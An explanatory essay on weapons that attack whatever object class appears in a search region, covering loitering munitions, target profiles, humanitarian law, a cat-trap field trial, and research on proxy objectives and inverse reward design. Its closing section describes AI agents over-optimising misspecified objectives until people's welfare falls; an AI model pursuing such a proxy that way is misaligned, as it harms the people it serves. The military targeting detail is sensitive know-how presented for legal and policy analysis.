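# Targets defined by place and object class: how broad specifications cause unintended harm

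## How a weapon is given a region and a class of objects to search for

Most weapons go where a person aims them, but some search for targets that fit a description. The person who launches one sets an area, a period of time and a kind of object, such as a radar or a tank, and the weapon attacks whatever it finds there that fits. Nobody chooses the individual target beforehand. Land mines are the crudest example. Some torpedoes and missiles work in much the same way, and since the 1980s so have certain small aircraft that carry an explosive charge. The instruction covers every object of that kind in the area, which can include objects that the person who gave it neither wanted nor had the right to hit.

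A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that can search an area for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a survey of 24 models that at least 16 states have acquired, places it between the missile and the drone. It can attack only once, like a missile, but it can circle like a drone until a target appears. Armies have used these weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

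Circling separates loitering munitions from older guided weapons. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts them with the HARM, a homing missile that also attacks air defences. A person directs the HARM, which then has only a short flight in which to find its target. A loitering munition has far longer, so its operator can launch it without knowing where the target is, or whether there is one.

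A weapon that attacks by description needs a way to tell which objects fit. The more elaborate systems use automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". The software first detects the parts of a radar, infrared or camera image that stand out from the background and might be objects. It then classifies each one by comparing it with stored information about the classes and finding the best match, usually with a score for how close the match is. If the score is high enough, the software reports an object of that class to a person or directly to the weapon's controls. The report contains only a label and a position, with no information about who owns a truck, who is driving it or why.

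A weapon attacks when its sensors detect an object that matches its target profile, the pattern of sensor data set to trigger an attack. A target profile need not involve software. In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, gives the pressure mine as the plainest case. An anti-personnel mine is designed for enemy soldiers, but its spring responds only to weight, so its profile is "anything heavier than about 10 kg", which civilians, animals and cars also fit. An anti-vehicle mine differs mainly in having a higher threshold, around 150 kg, and more explosive. Other profiles use the heat-shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the signal of a radar. Article 36 calls the profile "always only an approximation of intent" because it uses something a sensor can measure to stand for the intended target.

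### From the instruction to the attack

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is the simple case, and some call it the first loitering munition. It attacks the radars that air defences depend on. A radar gives itself away by transmitting, but its crew can move it or switch it off, so an attacker often knows that a radar is somewhere about without having a position to aim at. Bode and Watts quote a trade-press description of such weapons as meant to "hit targets that you know are there, but not exactly where". Their account of the Harpy, together with the entry in Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, gives this sequence:

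1. The operator sets the search region, the area within which the weapon may look for and attack matching objects. The Harpy flies there along a preset route or by satellite coordinates. IAI gives its range as 200 km.
2. The time window opens when the Harpy arrives and begins to circle. It closes at the latest when the aircraft can no longer fly, and IAI gives the endurance as nine hours.
3. The target profile is a set of radio frequencies, fixed before launch. The seeker, a radio receiver in the aircraft, compares the signals it picks up with that set.
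4. On a match, the Harpy can home in on the source and destroy it without further approval. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon can break off and go back to circling.

No one names a particular radar at any step. The operator has decided to destroy whatever enemy radars are in that area during those hours, and the Harpy hits whichever one happens to be transmitting. IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025), a brochure for the current version, describes a weapon that finds and destroys "enemy radar targets", but the seeker measures a radio signal. The operator infers that the signal comes from the enemy, based on the choice of frequencies, place and time. This inference is usually safe for air-defence radars behind an enemy's front line, since hardly anyone else runs them there, but the weapon cannot check it.

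It is unclear whether any military has used the Harpy in this autonomous mode. IAI calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and advertises its success in combat, but an operator may have approved the targets in those cases. Around 2000, IAI was working on a datalink that would let an operator designate targets for the Harpy from a distance. Bode and Watts could not verify when armed forces use each mode. In the catalogue, Watts and Bode warn that a feature in a brochure may never have been fielded, because the rules under which soldiers operate these systems are not public. The Harpy therefore shows how such an instruction works but is poor evidence of how often anyone has given one.

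The same four steps apply to objects that transmit nothing, if a camera and an image classifier replace the radio receiver. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes how developers train an algorithm on a very good set of images of, say, Russian tanks, and the munition then flies to an area, switches on its seeker and looks for them. The change of sensor matters because civilians very often own vehicles but seldom own air-defence radars. IAI has moved some way in this direction with the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy that carries both a radar seeker and cameras. In 2023 the catalogue reported that it could attack on its own only when using the radar seeker, and that a person guided it against everything else. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets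 of all types", and IAI's product page offers a choice of operator control or full autonomy. *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI's HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an American company has agreed to make IAI's loitering munitions and market them to the US Department of War.

Much of the public argument about such weapons is about autonomy. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes this as the standard view. A United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026. Neither definition addresses how broadly the target is described. Under these definitions, a torpedo with the recorded sound of one warship is as autonomous as a munition that attacks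 anything with a hot engine, although the two would behave very differently in a busy strait or on a busy road.

### Marking an object, naming a status, naming a class

The three ways to tell a weapon or a soldier what to attack differ in what somebody must know about the object beforehand.

An operator can mark one individual object as the target. In the mode IAI advertises, its Harop munition circles in a holding area while the operator looks through its camera, selects a target on the video and orders the attack. The munition then tracks that object and dives on it, though the operator can still call off the attack. A gunner who fires at a map position does something similar, since Article 36 describes such fire as force applied to a "where and when" that a person has judged to coincide with the target. In both cases, a person has to consider a particular object in a particular place,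 such as a truck, and form some view of whose it is and what it is doing, even if that judgment is poor or based on bad intelligence.

A commander can also specify targets by status, such as anything that belongs to the enemy's forces. Soldiers routinely receive such orders, but carrying them out requires knowledge of ownership, allegiance or use, which sensors do not measure. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Whether he may be attacked depends on his purpose, which a camera might not reveal. He remains a protected civilian if he means to sell the weapons, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he is directly participating in hostilities and may be attacked while he does so.

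The instruction can instead name a class of objects within an area, such as "attack trucks in this valley until noon." The weapon can then carry out the attack without anyone knowing, or even asking, who owns or uses the truck it hits. It needs only the area, the time limit and the target profile. Any knowledge of ownership comes from a general belief, formed beforehand, about all the trucks in the valley, for instance that only the enemy drives there. If that belief is wrong about one truck, no later step will catch the error.

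An instruction about object class is often mistaken for one about status. "Russian tanks" seems to specify allegiance, but an image classifier can only learn what the tanks look like, and a captured tank keeps its shape. Article 36 objects to addressing this with exceptions, such as "trucks, unless a red cross is visible", because they reverse the legal presumption that people and things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. A list of recognisable exceptions leaves it to civilians to show the right signs.

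A person can also make the final decision after the machine has searched. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, split an attack into separate tasks (finding, tracking, identifying and selecting a target, timing the shot, homing in) and point out that a machine may do some of them and a person the rest. A human is usually said to be "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval, and "on the loop" if it carries on unless a supervisor intervenes. Manufacturers of most loitering munitions on the market promise a human in the loop. A munition can then search by class and leave the choice of individual target to an operator, who has a video image and perhaps little time to find out what the class label leaves out.

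### What the law requires someone to know

The law of armed conflict requires that missing knowledge. Under its rule of distinction, those who fight must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian objects.

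Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military by nature. They were built for fighting and contribute to it more or less wherever they are, so their legal status is unlikely to change between launch and impact. It can change, though, since a tank in a museum fails the second test. A van that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front is a military objective by use, and only while that use lasts. When it goes back to delivering bread, it is a civilian object again, even though its shape, engine and heat haven't changed.

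An object's class largely settles whether it is a lawful target if the object is military by nature, but hardly at all if it is military only by use. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set for the signature of a particular type of enemy submarine, but a weapon set for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Because the user will not choose the individual target, the ICRC holds that the user must judge in advance whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. In its view, activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it too.

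In law, collateral damage is the incidental death, injury or destruction that an attack on a lawful target causes to civilians and civilian objects around it. The law tolerates some of this harm, but forbids an attack if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. If a munition hits a tank and the blast wrecks a civilian truck parked alongside, the truck is collateral damage, and the expected harm to it can be weighed against the advantage of destroying the tank. But if the munition hits a civilian truck because it was set to attack trucks, as with the fleeing civilians, the truck is the target. Destroying it brings no military advantage to weigh against the harm, so the questions become whether anyone distinguished it from a military truck and what the person who launched the weapon should have foreseen.

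Some draw a less clear line between distinction and proportionality for weapons that search an area. Article 36, discussing a munition that homes on engine heat where civilian and military vehicles mix, treats the civilian vehicles as relevant to both. Some states want military advantage assessed over an attack as a whole. If a deployment that strikes eleven military trucks and one civilian truck counts as a single attack, the civilian truck can look like incidental damage from striking the other eleven. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as one attack. In its own view, each strike on an object the weapon selects is a separate attack that must be lawful by itself, so the military advantage of striking the eleven trucks cannot justify striking the civilian one.

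## Three kinds of harm from a description that is too broad

Hitting eleven military trucks for every civilian one would be a good result for a munition set to attack trucks. Whether a deployment comes close to that ratio depends mostly on how many civilian trucks are in the area. Even software that never mistakes anything else for a truck can do little to improve it.

The instruction and the intention behind it cover different sets of objects. The specified set is every object of the named class in the search region during the permitted time. The intended set is the objects that the person giving the instruction wants attacked and may lawfully attack. For "attack trucks in this valley until noon", the specified set contains every truck in the valley that morning, including those belonging to a dairy or a removal firm. The intended set may be only the enemy's supply trucks.

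Article 36 draws the problem as two overlapping circles, one for the intended targets and one for whatever fits the target profile. Unintended attacks hit objects that are in the profile circle but outside the circle of intended targets. But these include both objects that belong to the class and objects that only resemble it, and attacks on the two groups have different causes.

A same-class non-target is an object correctly recognised as belonging to the class but outside the intended set, such as a civilian truck in the valley. The mistake is in the instruction, which specified trucks when the person meant only enemy trucks. A lookalike is an object outside the class that the recogniser wrongly reports as belonging to it, such as a shed that resembles a truck from above. This is a recognition error, because the instruction didn't cover sheds. Bystander harm is harm to people or things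 near whatever object is attacked. It depends on the warhead and on where the object is.

A non-target belongs to the same class as the target if a perfect recogniser of the named class would still report it, and is a lookalike if the recogniser would ignore it. Such a recogniser would report the dairy's truck but not the shed. The distinction depends on how the class is named. If the instruction says "military trucks", the dairy's truck counts as a lookalike, although, as with "Russian tanks", the recogniser has no new feature to go by.

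### Counting the wrong reports

The average number of wrong reports to expect from a search is:

*expected wrong reports = (same-class non-targets × true-report rate) + (lookalike candidates × false-report rate)*

The true-report rate is the chance that the recogniser reports an object of the class when the sensor scans it. The false-report rate is the chance that the recogniser reports an object outside the class as a member. Lookalike candidates are all the objects outside the class that the sensor scans, since the recogniser might misreport any of them. The formula assumes that the sensor scans each object once and that the rates are the same for every object. In practice, the counts grow with the area and time searched, and rates measured in tests may not hold in the field.

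Suppose engineers improve the recogniser so that it misses fewer trucks and mistakes fewer sheds for trucks. The number of lookalikes it reports falls towards zero, but the number of same-class non-targets rises because it also finds more civilian trucks. Whether the total rises or falls depends on how many lookalikes and civilian trucks there are.

Attacks can also harm bystanders, whether they hit intended targets or mistaken ones. The expected total of this harm is the number of attacks of both kinds multiplied by the average bystander harm per attack. Article 36 notes that a warhead that throws blast and fragments over a wide area does far more of this harm than a single projectile. According to the ICRC, the harm also depends on where and when the strike happens, neither of which the user knows at launch. Better recognition does not reduce the bystander harm from each attack, and it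 increases the total if more reports lead to more attacks.

A person may check a report before it leads to an attack. For a single loitering munition, which attacks only once, the important figure is the share of reports that are correct.

### An invented example

These numbers are made up for illustration. A large region holds 20 military trucks, 200 civilian trucks and 2,000 other objects. The class is "truck", and the intended set is the 20 military trucks. The recogniser has a true-report rate of 0.9 and a false-report rate of 0.01. A smaller region drawn around the enemy's positions holds 15 military trucks, 5 civilian trucks and 200 other objects.

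| | Military trucks reported | Civilian trucks reported | Other objects reported | Share of reports that are intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large region, ordinary recogniser | 18 | 180 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Large region, perfect recogniser | 20 | 200 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Small region, ordinary recogniser | 13.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 67.5% |
| Small region, perfect recogniser | 15 | 5 | 0 | 75% |

The ordinary recogniser classifies about 98% of the objects in the large region correctly, yet only one in twelve of the objects it reports is a military truck. If twelve munitions each attacked a reported object at random, they would hit on average one military truck, ten civilian trucks and one other object.

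A perfect recogniser would barely help. It would no longer report the 20 lookalikes, but it would report the 20 civilian trucks that the ordinary recogniser missed, so the number of wrong reports would stay at 200. The totals match only because of the numbers chosen. With more civilian trucks in the region, a perfect recogniser would produce more wrong reports than the ordinary one.

Shrinking the region cuts the wrong reports from 200 to 6.5 with the same ordinary recogniser. It also puts five of the 20 military trucks out of reach, which is one reason a commander might prefer the larger region even after seeing the table.

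In the example's large region, 180 of the 200 wrong reports (90%) are correct recognitions of civilian trucks, so they result from the instruction rather than a software fault. In the small region, the share is 69%. Investigators who looked only for software faults in the large-region deployment would miss the cause of 90% of the wrong reports.

### The same result as odds

Suppose the recogniser has reported an object and it really is a truck. The odds that it is military follow from the numbers above. The expected number of military trucks reported is the number present times the chance that the recogniser reports each one, and the same goes for civilian trucks. Dividing one by the other gives:

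*odds that a reported truck is military = (military trucks ÷ civilian trucks in the region) × (chance of reporting a military truck ÷ chance of reporting a civilian truck)*

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The ratio of trucks describes the region, and the ratio of chances measures how much more likely the target profile is to match a military truck than a civilian one.

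A profile that matches any truck has a ratio of chances of 1, because it matches both sorts equally well. The odds then depend only on the mix of trucks in the region. They are 20 to 200, or 1 to 10, in the large region and 15 to 5, or 3 to 1, in the small one. These odds correspond to the 9.1% and 75% in the table. The other two figures are lower because they also count lookalikes. Raising the true-report rate from 0.9 to 1 doesn't change these odds, because it raises both chances equally.

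Moving to the small region multiplied the odds by 30. To get the same improvement in the large region, the profile would have to match military trucks 30 times as often as civilian ones, for instance 90% of the military trucks and 3% of the civilian ones. That would require a feature that nearly all military trucks have and very few civilian trucks do. A profile can also match civilian trucks more often than military ones. Armies hide their trucks under nets and trees while civilians leave theirs in the open, so a recogniser might report 60% of the military trucks and 90% of the civilian ones. The odds in the large region would then be 1 to 15.

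Some weapons can use a feature of this kind. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal analysis of who must check a target and when, observes that the Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, a hostile radar's emission. The ratio of chances is high if military and civilian radars transmit differently. But Wood (2025), who defends autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, acknowledges that anti-radar missiles can home in on civilian radar stations. A truck recogniser, by contrast, matches a shape that military and civilian trucks share.

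The United States uses similar reasoning in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the UN expert group. The paper discusses when a person may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military target. According to the paper, relying on the machine in combat is reasonable if it has a very low rate of "false positives" and the context supports the assessment, for example because intelligence reports point to the same threat. If the false-positive rate is significant, the context contradicts the assessment, and there is no hurry, the person should look for more information first. Unlike the odds form, the paper gives no rule for combining the error rate with the context.

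The definition of a false positive also matters. In the American paper, it is a civilian object that the machine mistakes for a military one. A developer testing a truck recogniser may well count only objects that are not trucks but are mistaken for them. In the invented large region, the developer's rate is 1%, but the recogniser reports 200 of the 2,200 objects that are not military trucks, or about 9%. A commander who took the developer's figure for the American one would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about nine.

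### Four hard cases

Attacking by class works best for tanks, because almost no civilian owns one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region holds 20 enemy tanks, no other tanks and 2,000 other objects, and that the recogniser has the same error rates as before. It correctly reports 18 tanks and mistakes 20 other objects for tanks, so 47% of its reports are right. All the wrong reports come from faulty recognition, so better engineering could remove them, and a perfect recogniser would raise the share of correct reports to 100%.

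Wood has this situation in mind when he argues that in wars between regular armies, telling lawful from unlawful targets is often a matter of recognising objects. He accepts that this can fail. Some anti-tank weapons respond to engine noise or ground vibrations, and these can misidentify construction or farm machinery as armour. Sari makes the related point that knowing rocket launchers are military by nature does not establish whether a sensor has found a rocket launcher or a lorry. Even a description limited to tanks covers a few that are not targets, including the attacker's own.

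Choosing a region without civilians removes most of the problem for trucks as well. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most of today's autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep them out. The rules for certain land mines also require a marked and fenced area that soldiers watch. But the fence can decay and the soldiers may have to flee, as Article 36 notes, while the mines stay active. An area without civilians can also still contain people whom nobody may attack, such as soldiers too badly wounded to fight.

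An object can quickly leave the intended set, for example when a tank crew surrenders. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. If the crew does so from inside the tank, an attack on the tank would kill people who may not be attacked, so the tank has become a same-class non-target even though its shape and heat haven't changed. If the crew has climbed out and is standing beside the tank, the empty tank may still be a lawful target, and harm to the crew is bystander harm. The three-part split puts these cases under different headings even though the same strike could kill the same people in both. This is a little awkward, but the headings point to different remedies. A smaller warhead might spare a crew standing some distance away, but it wouldn't help a crew still inside.

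Wood and the ICRC disagree about how far machines could recognise surrender. Wood says that those who surrender must make it clear, and that machines can reliably recognise actions such as laying down arms and raising hands. He thinks vehicle crews pose a further difficulty, but one that can be overcome. The ICRC replies that such gestures make sense only in context, and that states do not even agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. The dispute hardly matters for a munition whose target profile is the shape of a tank, because that profile contains nothing about the crew.

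An ambulance built on a truck chassis is a truck, so a truck recogniser that detects it is working correctly. An army ambulance may also have the same paint and model of chassis as the army's other trucks. If so, a profile that gets better at picking out military trucks protects the dairy's truck but puts the ambulance in more danger. Tightening the region around the fighting may not help either, because the wounded are there. Recognising the red cross or red crescent could help, but Article 36 objects that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are not always visible. Wood mentions that Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have both used civilian vehicles for medical evacuation, supplies and assaults. In such a war, whether a vehicle looks military is a poor guide to whether it is a lawful target or an ambulance.

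The worked example counted all 20 military trucks as intended targets. If two of them were ambulances, the intended share of reports in the large region would fall from 8.3% to 7.4%, and counting civilian trucks would not reveal the drop.

### Wrong hits as a form of collateral damage

If a commander expects to hit some civilian trucks and accepts this in order to hit the military ones, it might seem not to matter whether the civilian trucks are targets or bystanders. Wood makes the most developed argument for treating the two alike. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, usually with five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can destroy the building with a bomb, which would kill everyone in it, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons. The drone is expected to kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a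 telephone receiver for a pistol.

An opponent would say that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone targets them, which the law forbids. Wood answers that only people can carry out attacks in the legal sense. The attacker has directed both weapons at the same lawful target, the command centre, knowing that both will kill civilians. If the expected deaths from the bomb are acceptable, the smaller number from the drone must be too, and the law may even require the attacker to choose the drone.

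The comparison is hard to fault on the number of deaths, but it fits the valley poorly in other ways. Somebody has identified the command centre as a military objective, and the drone searches only inside it. In the valley, somebody has identified only a class of object. The United States allows that an area can itself be a military objective, which might make a whole region comparable to the building, but that is easier to believe about a mountain pass than about a valley where 200 civilian trucks operate. The drone's victims are also people it wrongly takes to be armed, and better recognition would save the cleaner with the mop but not the dairy's driver.

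The mix of trucks is just as important even if Wood is right about the law. He would weigh the expected civilian losses against the military advantage, and in the large region the munitions would hit ten civilian trucks for each military one. The ICRC would take that ratio as evidence that the attack is indiscriminate and would not go on to weigh losses against advantage. Their disagreement matters more in practice in the small region, where the munitions would hit one civilian truck for every three military ones and a commander with an important enough objective might find the loss proportionate.

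### What a commander knows about the region

One objection to the invented example is that no competent commander would launch truck-hunting munitions into a region with ten civilian trucks for every military one. Commanders choose a region because they know something about who is in it. The United States gives the example of a commander who expects a tank attack and lays anti-tank mines at a mountain pass. It holds that this can be lawful even though the commander doesn't know which tanks will come, or whether any will. Wood adds that commanders already have to know the risks to civilians in an area when they use artillery and bombs.

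The objection is valid but incomplete. Knowledge of where the enemy is enters the odds form through the ratio of military to civilian trucks, but a report that fifteen enemy trucks are in the valley doesn't give the number of civilian trucks. If there are five, three quarters of the trucks in the valley are military. If there are fifteen, half are military, and if there are forty-five, only a quarter are, even though the report is correct in each case.

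In the ICRC's view, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not know what else could trigger the weapon. That knowledge also has to stay current. A dawn count of civilian trucks in a valley is of little use once families start fleeing through it at ten.

Courts have been unwilling to infer from the character of an area that what is in it is military. Sari cites the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over attacks on Sarajevo. In 2009 the judges rejected a defence based on the nature of the zones attacked and required a case-by-case distinction between military and civilian. Sari concludes that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object and lasts until someone or something has identified it, so a commander cannot fully meet that duty at launch. This conflicts with the ICRC's demand for a complete judgment in advance, but on either view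 a munition searching for trucks can confirm only that an object is a truck, not that it is a military target.

A commander's general knowledge is enough when the class has hardly any members outside the intended set, as with enemy tanks at the mountain pass. The commander then needs to rule out lookalikes such as excavators and know where friendly tanks are. General knowledge can also be enough for a more common class if somebody controls who enters the region until the weapon is no longer active. In both cases, the commander's estimate can be somewhat wrong without much effect on the outcome.

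An open valley with civilian traffic offers no such margin. The commander would need a reliable, current count of the civilian trucks. Past traffic or a survey of local farms might give a rough figure, but an accurate one requires somebody to look at the trucks and tell which are civilian. A person who can do that could usually mark the military trucks individually instead.

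## Why a description that works in one place fails in another

The instruction "attack trucks" works on a desert road that only the enemy's army uses, but it fails in a farming valley, where civilians drive trucks too. The instruction leaves out the condition that made it safe on the road, so anyone who copies it can easily overlook that condition.

AI researchers call an instruction like this a proxy objective, meaning a goal given to an agent in place of the real aim, usually because the real aim is too complicated to write down or depends on things the agent can't measure. The proxy matches the real aim under the conditions the designer had in mind but may not match it elsewhere. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on how such goals go wrong, assumes that the proxy reflects what the designer wants and carries no further information about the environment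 the agent will meet. When an instruction defines targets by region and class, the class is a proxy for what an object does, and the region is a proxy for whose it is. The region is usually less dependable because the traffic in it can change within an hour.

### A trap that recognises cats

In war, people can seldom check afterwards what a weapon hit and what it passed over, but Australian conservationists have tried the same kind of instruction with a camera running. Feral cats kill large numbers of native animals in Australia. The Felixer, a device placed beside a track, squirts poison gel onto the side of a passing cat, which later licks it off. In *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*, Chambers, Wayne and colleagues (2023) explain that laser sensors, joined by a camera in newer models, feed software that determines whether the animal "fits the criteria for a cat".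 The class is therefore "cat" and the search region is the strip of ground in front of the trap, while the intended set is feral cats.

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-month trial of up to nine of these traps in Sturt National Park, in the desert of north-western New South Wales. The traps photographed whatever they detected, so the researchers could identify most of the 17,425 detections.

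| What passed the trap | Passes | Firings | Share fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1,144 | 292 | 25.5% |
| Foxes (also a target) | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Red kangaroos | 1,191 | 8 | 0.7% |
| Euros (a smaller kangaroo) | 39 | 1 | 2.6% |
| Greater bilbies (a burrowing marsupial) | 164 | 1 | 0.6% |
| People | 273 | 0 | 0% |
| Vehicles | 2,389 | 0 | 0% |
| Wind-blown debris and the like | 3,527 | 1 | 0.03% |
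| Everything else, mostly rodents and birds | 8,694 | 0 | 0% |

The traps fired at 11 of about 16,280 non-targets, a false-report rate of 0.07%. One of the 11 was a tumbleweed in a dust storm. The traps fired 304 times in total, and 96% of those firings were at a cat or a fox.

The traps did not fire at three quarters of the cats, partly by design. The software does not fire when a cat is moving too fast or at too sharp an angle for the gel to land properly, and for most of the trial the park authority allowed only a "conservative" setting. The traps fired at 20% to 23% of cats and 0.4% of kangaroos on that setting, and at 40% to 43% of cats and 2.25% of kangaroos on the looser "standard" setting. The newest model, which uses an image classifier, fired at 44% of cats and no non-targets. This is encouraging, but the model was available for only 601 nights, and the older models would have made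 only one or two wrong firings in that time.

The wrong firings probably did little harm either. The poison was 1080, which these native animals tolerate well. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a 25 kg red kangaroo would have to swallow ten doses to reach the amount that kills half of such animals.

None of these figures covers pet cats, the non-targets that belong to the same class as the targets. Pedler and colleagues count all 1,144 cats as feral, which is reasonable in a desert national park, so their "target specificity" of 99.93% measures only how rarely the traps fired at anything other than cats or foxes. The researchers had also fitted some feral cats with satellite collars to track what happened to them, and the traps fired at collared cats nine times, as intended. A collar is the most familiar sign that a cat has an owner, and at least this kind of collar did not stop the traps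 from firing.

The placement of the traps protects pets in these trials. *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* (2020) describes the Felixer as a device for remote areas and reports a trial inside a fenced paddock in South Australia. Farmland is closer to people's homes, and the Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (2023) knew of only two trials on private property, one of them its own. *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete*, from Natural Resources Kangaroo Island, describes a farm trial in which six traps fired at 13 of the 20 feral cats they encountered and did not fire in more than 1,300 encounters with other animals. The farmer and the neighbours had all agreed to cooperate. They would also have owned most of the pets likely to wander past, so their cooperation probably protected those pets more than the software did.

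If somebody moved one of these traps to a lane behind a row of houses, where nine in ten passing cats are pets, about nine in ten of the cats it hit would be pets, and its specificity could still be 99.93%. The looser setting would roughly double the number of pets hit. The poison wouldn't protect them either, because people chose it to kill cats. Even a correct hit could endanger others, since some poisoned cats in the desert trial may have travelled up to 1.3 km before they died. Pedler and colleagues advise caution near dwellings for this reason.

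A new place can also have new lookalikes. The forests of south-western Australia are home to the numbat, a small striped marsupial that was absent from the desert trial. *Felixer trials in the southern jarrah forest* (2023), a report from Western Australia's conservation department (DBCA), describes how researchers first tested the traps on numbats in pens, then set them up in the forest to take photographs only, and loaded the poison afterwards. A photographs-only run behind the houses would also reveal the pets, if somebody checked the pictures and could tell which cats had owners.

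### Treating the instruction as evidence

A machine might be able to notice when it is no longer in the conditions its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for this and illustrates it with a robot that drives to a target. The robot's engineer expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function (a formula that scores what the robot does) that favours quick routes and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the formula doesn't account for it. If the robot later meets lava and follows the formula literally, it may drive straight in.

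Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the formula as evidence of what the engineer wants, which the robot should read in the light of where she expected to use it. They assume that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in the environment they have in mind:

*chance of choosing a formula ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the intended environment)*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β represents a more competent designer. "True value" is measured against the engineer's real aim, which the robot doesn't know. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible aim, given the formula she chose. If the intended environment has no lava, an aim that forbids lava and an aim that ignores it lead to the same driving there. The formula is equally good evidence for either aim, so the robot should remain unsure whether her aim forbids lava.

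The robot then samples aims that the engineer might have and picks the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. Some of those aims penalise lava heavily, so the robot drives round it.

The cat trap shows how this could make the same instruction produce different behaviour in different places. Suppose that killing a feral cat is worth 1 and killing a pet is worth *c*, which might be 0 or might be −50. No pets live in the national park, so *c* makes no difference there, and the instruction "kill cats" gives no clue to its value. A cautious trap would plan for −50. If *p* is the chance that a passing cat is feral, then firing is worth:

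*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−50)

This is above zero only if *p* is more than about 98%. The trap would keep firing in the park but not behind the houses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and it also did well with only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the label. On most maps the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square "target", which made that square attractive to the robot. A weapon that acts on the label "truck" has a similar problem, because the label discards whatever was unusual about the object.

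The cat trap has a worse problem than the lava case because a pet cat produces the same readings as a feral one, while lava produces different readings from grass and dirt. Inverse reward design also covers only aims that can be expressed in terms of what the robot measures, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it will do badly if the true aim isn't among them. Ownership can't be expressed in terms of size, speed and angle, so a trap that measures those would not register a pet as unusual and would fire. To do better, the trap would need information about its surroundings, such as how many people and cars go by, and its designer would need to have made a change in that information count as a reason for doubt. Inverse reward design therefore protects unfamiliar objects better than familiar-looking ones whose ownership differs.

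Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, including an unexpected pot of gold. What counts as cautious also depends on the baseline against which the designer compares each plan. If the baseline is staying at the start, a very uncertain robot hardly moves. In the researchers' tests, the robot did best when the baseline was typical behaviour on the training map, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. For a trap or a munition, the obvious baseline is to hold fire. The researchers also expect that the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

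### What optimisation adds

Inverse reward design deals with an agent that encounters something its designer forgot. An agent can also do damage without encountering anything new if it pursues its objective hard enough. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about objectives that omit some of what a person cares about.

The model describes the world by a list of attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. The theorem is that if the robot pushes that objective as far as it will go, the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the objective mentions.

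The result depends on strong assumptions. The robot has to optimise completely, and at least one of the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. The person's preferences and the resource limit must also together ensure that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this last condition is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee.

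Their illustration is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because well-being is very hard to measure.

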